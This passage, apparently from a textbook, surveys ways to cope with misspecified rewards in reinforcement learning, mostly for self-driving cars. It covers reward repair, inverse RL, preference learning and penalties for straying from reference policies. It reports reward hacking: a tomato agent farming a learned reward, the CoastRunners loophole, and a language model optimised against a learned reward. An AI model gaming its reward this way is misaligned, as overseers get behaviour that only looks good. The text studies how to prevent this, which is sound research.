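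A computer supplied all the answers, using the true reward with some random errors. In traffic, each round compares each of 19 drives by one policy with each of 19 by the other, which makes 361 questions. A person could answer them all by watching the 38 drives and ranking them. The pandemic task needs 158 simulated epidemics per round, which experts would take much longer to judge. In the tomato task, the policies got worse when the researchers doubled the noise, so an answer that once had a 90% chance of being right had only a 75% chance.

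The reference policy doesn't have to be good. An untrained network with random settings worked about as well, because the reference policy serves as a contrast to whatever the trained policy is exploiting. However, the written reward must contain some useful information. When the method started from a random reward in the tomato task, it did not reach near-optimal performance.

Repair can also stop too early. For example, the corrected reward might produce a car that merges better than the reference driver but still brakes too hard. People would prefer the trained car in every comparison, and the reward would already rank the two the same way, so the algorithm would change little. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a policy that has stopped changing is at least as good as the reference policy, but they also give an example in which it is not the best possible.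 In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse, so the reward still had some faults.

### Inferring the reward from driving

Designers can also infer the reward from recorded driving instead of writing a formula for it. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning* because it starts with good behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, which is the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning.

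Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose a careful driver always keeps the toy car in the centre. One explanation is a reward of +1 for each step in the centre and nothing at the edges. Another is +1 for each step anywhere on the road, minus half a point for changing position. Staying in the centre is a best policy under both. But if a gust of wind moves the car to the left position, steering back is better under the first reward and staying there is better under the second. We can't tell from the recordings which reward is right, because the driver was never at the edge.

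Some methods learn the reward and the policy together. A second network, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish the human's driving from the agent's, and the agent gets more reward when its driving looks human to the discriminator. As the agent improves, the discriminator has to detect finer differences. Training is hard to keep stable because each network's objective changes as the other learns.

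Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, replaced the learned reward with a fixed formula for closeness to a recorded human drive. The researchers, most of them at Mercedes-Benz, replay a recorded scene, let the agent drive the car that the human drove, and reward it at each step by

r = w e^(−aδ/κ) + (1 − w) e^(−b|v − v_h|)

Here δ is the distance between the agent's car and where the human was at that moment, and κ is how far the human moved during the last step. The speeds of the agent and the human are v and v_h, and a, b and w are settings. Dividing by κ allows larger errors at higher speeds. With a = 1 and ten steps a second, a car half a metre from the human's position gets 0.61 for position at 10 m/s and 0.78 at 20 m/s. The episode ends with a penalty if the car collides, leaves the road or strays too far from the recording.

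This differs from behavioural cloning because the agent has to live with its own mistakes. If it drifts half a metre to the left, the next observation comes from there, and it earns more by steering back. The table compares four ways of training the same network on nuPlan:

| Training method | Other cars replay the recording | Other cars react |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 53.6 | 32.4 |
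| Inverse reinforcement learning with a discriminator (AIRL) | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Cloning combined with a safety reward | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| Closeness to the recorded drive | 90.4 | 86.5 |

AIRL remained unstable even after the researchers added two techniques to stabilize it. The fixed formula was much easier to use in their runs, but one team's results can't show that inverse reinforcement learning is unsuitable for driving.

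In reactive traffic, DriveMLP also beat the best earlier planner that learned only from human driving, 86.5 to 83.3. It scored lower than CaRL, which got 90.6 with a hand-written reward that multiplies penalties together, and the rule-based planner PDM, which got 92.1.

Closeness to one recorded drive is also only a proxy for good driving. Suppose a car follows the same path as the human but two seconds later. At 10 m/s it is 20 metres behind, so the position term gives it almost nothing, although passengers might not notice the difference. A car that finds a safer line than the human also loses points. The formula also works only if the surrounding traffic replays the recording, because once other drivers react to something the human didn't do, the human's drive is no longer a sensible target. Canevaro and colleagues report remaining failures such as late braking, overshooting turns and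 missing gaps in traffic.

### Learning from comparisons, or from the written reward

Comparing two drives is often easier than demonstrating a good one, especially for someone who can't drive a simulated car well. In *preference learning*, the algorithm fits a whole reward to such comparisons. It uses the same probability formula as above but has no written reward to start from. Developers use this method to train language models to give answers that people prefer.

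The comparisons can fail to distinguish the true reward from a wrong one. In the tomato task of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the true reward gives a point for the first visit to each tomato. Whenever two recorded runs were compared, the better one had visited more tomatoes. A reward for standing on any tomato at any time fits those comparisons equally well, and the algorithm learned that reward from about 1,800 of them. The trained agent then stayed at a single tomato and collected points forever. This loophole resembles the boat's in CoastRunners, but it arose in a learned reward rather than one written by a person.

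A learned reward is therefore still a proxy. It can be accurate for the drives that people compared and wrong for others. Training moves the agent towards whatever drives the learned reward scores highest, even if they are unlike any that people saw. Laidlaw and colleagues measured this by training a language model on a small learned reward and using a larger, more robust one as the true reward. Without any constraint on the model, its true score fell from 16.4 to 9.2. They found that the larger reward could also be exploited with enough training.

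A third approach, *inverse reward design*, proposed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2017, treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer intended. It assumes that the designer wrote the formula with certain conditions in mind and checked that it led to good behaviour in them. Suppose a designer rewards progress, and every training map has dry roads. The formula led to good driving on those maps, so it is good evidence about the value of progress. It gives no evidence about ice, because any value for ice would have led to the same driving. An agent that considers all those possible values can avoid ice or ask someone, while an agent that took the formula literally would drive straight on.

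This protects against conditions that the designer forgot. But as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, it assumes that the written reward works well in the conditions the designer did consider. That assumption is false for the car on the slip road, because the reward for average speed fails in the simulator it was written for.

### Staying close to known driving

If the reward can't be trusted far from ordinary behaviour, the designer can keep the agent near that behaviour. The correlation bound of Laidlaw and colleagues suggests a particular way of doing this, which is to maximise

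J(π) − λ √χ²

where J(π) is the return under the proxy and χ² measures how far the policy's visits to states and actions have moved from the reference policy's. In theory, the weight λ should be σ̃√(1 − r²), with σ̃ the spread of the proxy reward under the reference policy and r its correlation with the true reward. A better proxy needs a weaker penalty.

Many systems instead compare the probabilities of actions, which is easier to calculate but can miss large differences in outcome. Suppose a reference driver on a slip road has a 0.01% chance per step of stopping for good, and the trained car has a 1% chance. The two policies choose nearly the same actions at each step. But after 300 steps, the length of an episode in the traffic task, the reference driver has stopped in 3% of drives and the trained car in 95%. The visits differ greatly because the trained car spends most of its time standing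 still.

A realistic road has too many states to count visits to each one, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio with a discriminator. It learns to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the reference policy's, and its output is used to estimate how many times as often the trained policy visits each one. The algorithm subtracts an amount proportional to that ratio from the reward, then updates the policy with PPO. If the trained car meets one situation 1,000 times as often as a human driver does and another ten times as often, the first loses 100 times as much reward as the second.

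The table shows the true reward for three of their tasks, with the best version of each penalty. Traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Insulin | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| Penalty on visits | −1.15 | −47.6 | −10.24 |
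| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

In the traffic task, the penalty on visits changed a disastrous result into a clear improvement on the reference policy, closing 84% of the gap to an agent trained on the true reward. The simpler penalty on actions closed 73%, so staying close to the reference policy in either sense gave most of the benefit. In the insulin task, only the penalty on visits helped.

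These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty. A designer who could measure the true reward would have little need for a proxy. The results can also vary a lot between runs. In traffic, one version of the visit penalty had a typical score of −1.34 across five runs but a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one run must have failed badly.

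Keeping an agent close to a reference policy can prevent it from finding a much better one, as the pandemic column shows. The reference policy there copies measures that governments took, and the agent trained on the true reward did far better by acting differently. The penalty on visits closed only 21% of the gap between the two. A car held close to human driving may likewise never learn to keep a safer distance than most people do.

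### Human-like cars in self-play

*SPACeR* applies the same principle to self-play. Its reference policy is a large network trained on recorded human driving. During practice, this network predicts how likely a human would be to take each possible next action. Each car gets extra reward for actions with a high predicted probability, and a penalty if its own probabilities differ from the network's. The penalty is a *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

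The extra reward and the penalty look similar but have different effects. Suppose 60% of human drivers pass an obstacle on the left and 40% on the right. A car earns the highest average extra reward by always passing on the left. The penalty is zero for a car that passes on the left 60% of the time, so it preserves the variety of human driving.

The experiments support this. Waymo's benchmark rates the realism of simulated traffic on a scale up to 1. Self-play with only the task reward scored 0.70 in this comparison. Adding the reward for likely actions gave 0.69, while adding the penalty instead gave 0.73. Keeping the penalty but removing the reward for reaching a destination raised the score to 0.74. The best network trained purely by imitation scored 0.77, but it is about 50 times larger and runs at a tenth of the speed.

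Even a poor reference was useful. Self-play cars trained with a small network that scored only 0.64 by itself scored 0.73, so the cars evidently learned more than they could have from the reference alone. However, some of the measured realism is credit for repeating what one driver happened to do. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a car park, and the simulated car lost points for going straight on, even though that was legal.

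SPACeR compares action probabilities instead of visits, so the guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues doesn't cover it. Staying close to how people drive may still improve the driving, as a little human data did for the self-play cars of Cornelisse and colleagues.

### Preparing for a wrong reward

The remaining options accept that the reward is wrong in some unknown way. Liu and colleagues consider every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under the reference policy, and train for the worst of them:

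maximise over π the minimum over R of J(π, R)

For any policy, the worst reward R can be calculated exactly. The policy is then improved under that reward, which changes the worst reward, and the process repeats.

In the progress-and-comfort example, suppose the reference driver scores 4 on each, and the designer knows only that a point of comfort is worth c points of progress, with c between 0.5 and 1. A drive that scores 7 on progress and 0 on comfort changes the intended score by 3 − 4c, which is between −1 and +1. Because the worst case is a loss, a car trained this way keeps the reference driver's style. If c is really 0.6, it misses an improvement of 0.6 points.

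This caution can become extreme when the set of possible rewards is very large, because the worst of them can give an arbitrarily large penalty in situations the reference driver never meets. Liu and colleagues therefore offer a second version that considers only weighted sums of known quantities, such as commuting time, acceleration and distance between cars. It also outputs the weights that would be worst for the trained policy, which a designer can use to revise the reward by hand.

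Both versions had better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, as expected, since they were trained to maximise those returns. A more independent test scored the finished traffic and pandemic policies on 1,000 random weightings of the known quantities. The first version had a higher average and less variation across a wide range of correlations. The second lost much of its advantage when the true reward included a quantity missing from its list.

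The designer also has to supply the correlation r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return, choosing r = 0.3 for traffic and r = 0.9 for insulin. Setting r too high leaves out the rewards that would do the most damage.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowers the score of any action whose value is in doubt:

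score = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

Here μ is the average estimate from several value tables, σ_m is how much the tables disagree, σ_h is how much human raters disagree, and λ, α and β are weights. With all three weights at 1, an action with an average estimate of 8 and both disagreements at 1 scores 2.7. An action with an average estimate of 5 and both disagreements at 0.1 scores 4.2, so the agent prefers it.

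Singha tested this on a grid of 100 squares with a goal worth 10 points and three traps that also gave points. Over the last 100 episodes, an ordinary agent entered traps about 4,290 times, and the cautious one 274 times. But the cautious agent's average reward was 1.23, against 166 for the ordinary one. Avoiding the traps explains most of that drop. But an agent that reliably reached a goal worth 10 should have scored well above 1.23, so the cautious agent probably seldom reached the goal. The raters were simulated, and the test did not involve driving.

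Disagreement between estimates is also an unreliable sign of error. Singha assumes that a reward is more likely to be wrong where estimates differ. On the slip road, ten value tables trained on average speed could all rate stopping highest, because under that reward it is the best action. The method would then not lower the score. It can help with rewards that are noisy or rarely tested, but not with an error that all the estimates share.

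### Choosing between the options

| Option | What it needs | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise by hand | Someone who can spot the fault and change the right term | Faults seen in trials | Faults that no trial has exposed |
| Repair with comparisons | An informative reward, a contrasting policy and hundreds or thousands of answers | Behaviour that earns too much | Room for improvement once the policy beats the reference |
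| Learn from demonstrations | Recordings of good driving | The need to write a full formula | Human faults, and doubt about what the driver wanted |
| Learn from comparisons alone | Many answers about varied drives | Preferences that are hard to write down | Loopholes in drives that nobody compared |
| Treat the written reward as evidence | A reward that works in the conditions its author considered | Conditions that the author forgot | Rewards that already fail in training |
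| Stay close to known driving | A good reference policy and a suitable penalty strength | Exploits that people rarely use | Improvements that people rarely make |
| Train for the worst case | A reference policy and an estimate of the correlation | Errors within the assumed range | Excessive caution, and errors outside that range |
| Discount uncertain rewards | Several independent estimates | Exploits where the estimates disagree | Mistakes that they share |

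The choice between repairing a reward and staying close to known behaviour depends partly on how good the reference policy is. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the two using weak reference policies. Repair did better, even though they had used the true reward to choose the best penalty for straying. Staying close can't help much when the known behaviour is poor. Most human drivers are competent, so a car's designer usually has a better reference than the ones in those tests, and recordings of human driving are plentiful. The designer could start with a penalty for straying from human driving, then use comparisons to find where the reward keeps the car from driving better or teaches it to drive badly.
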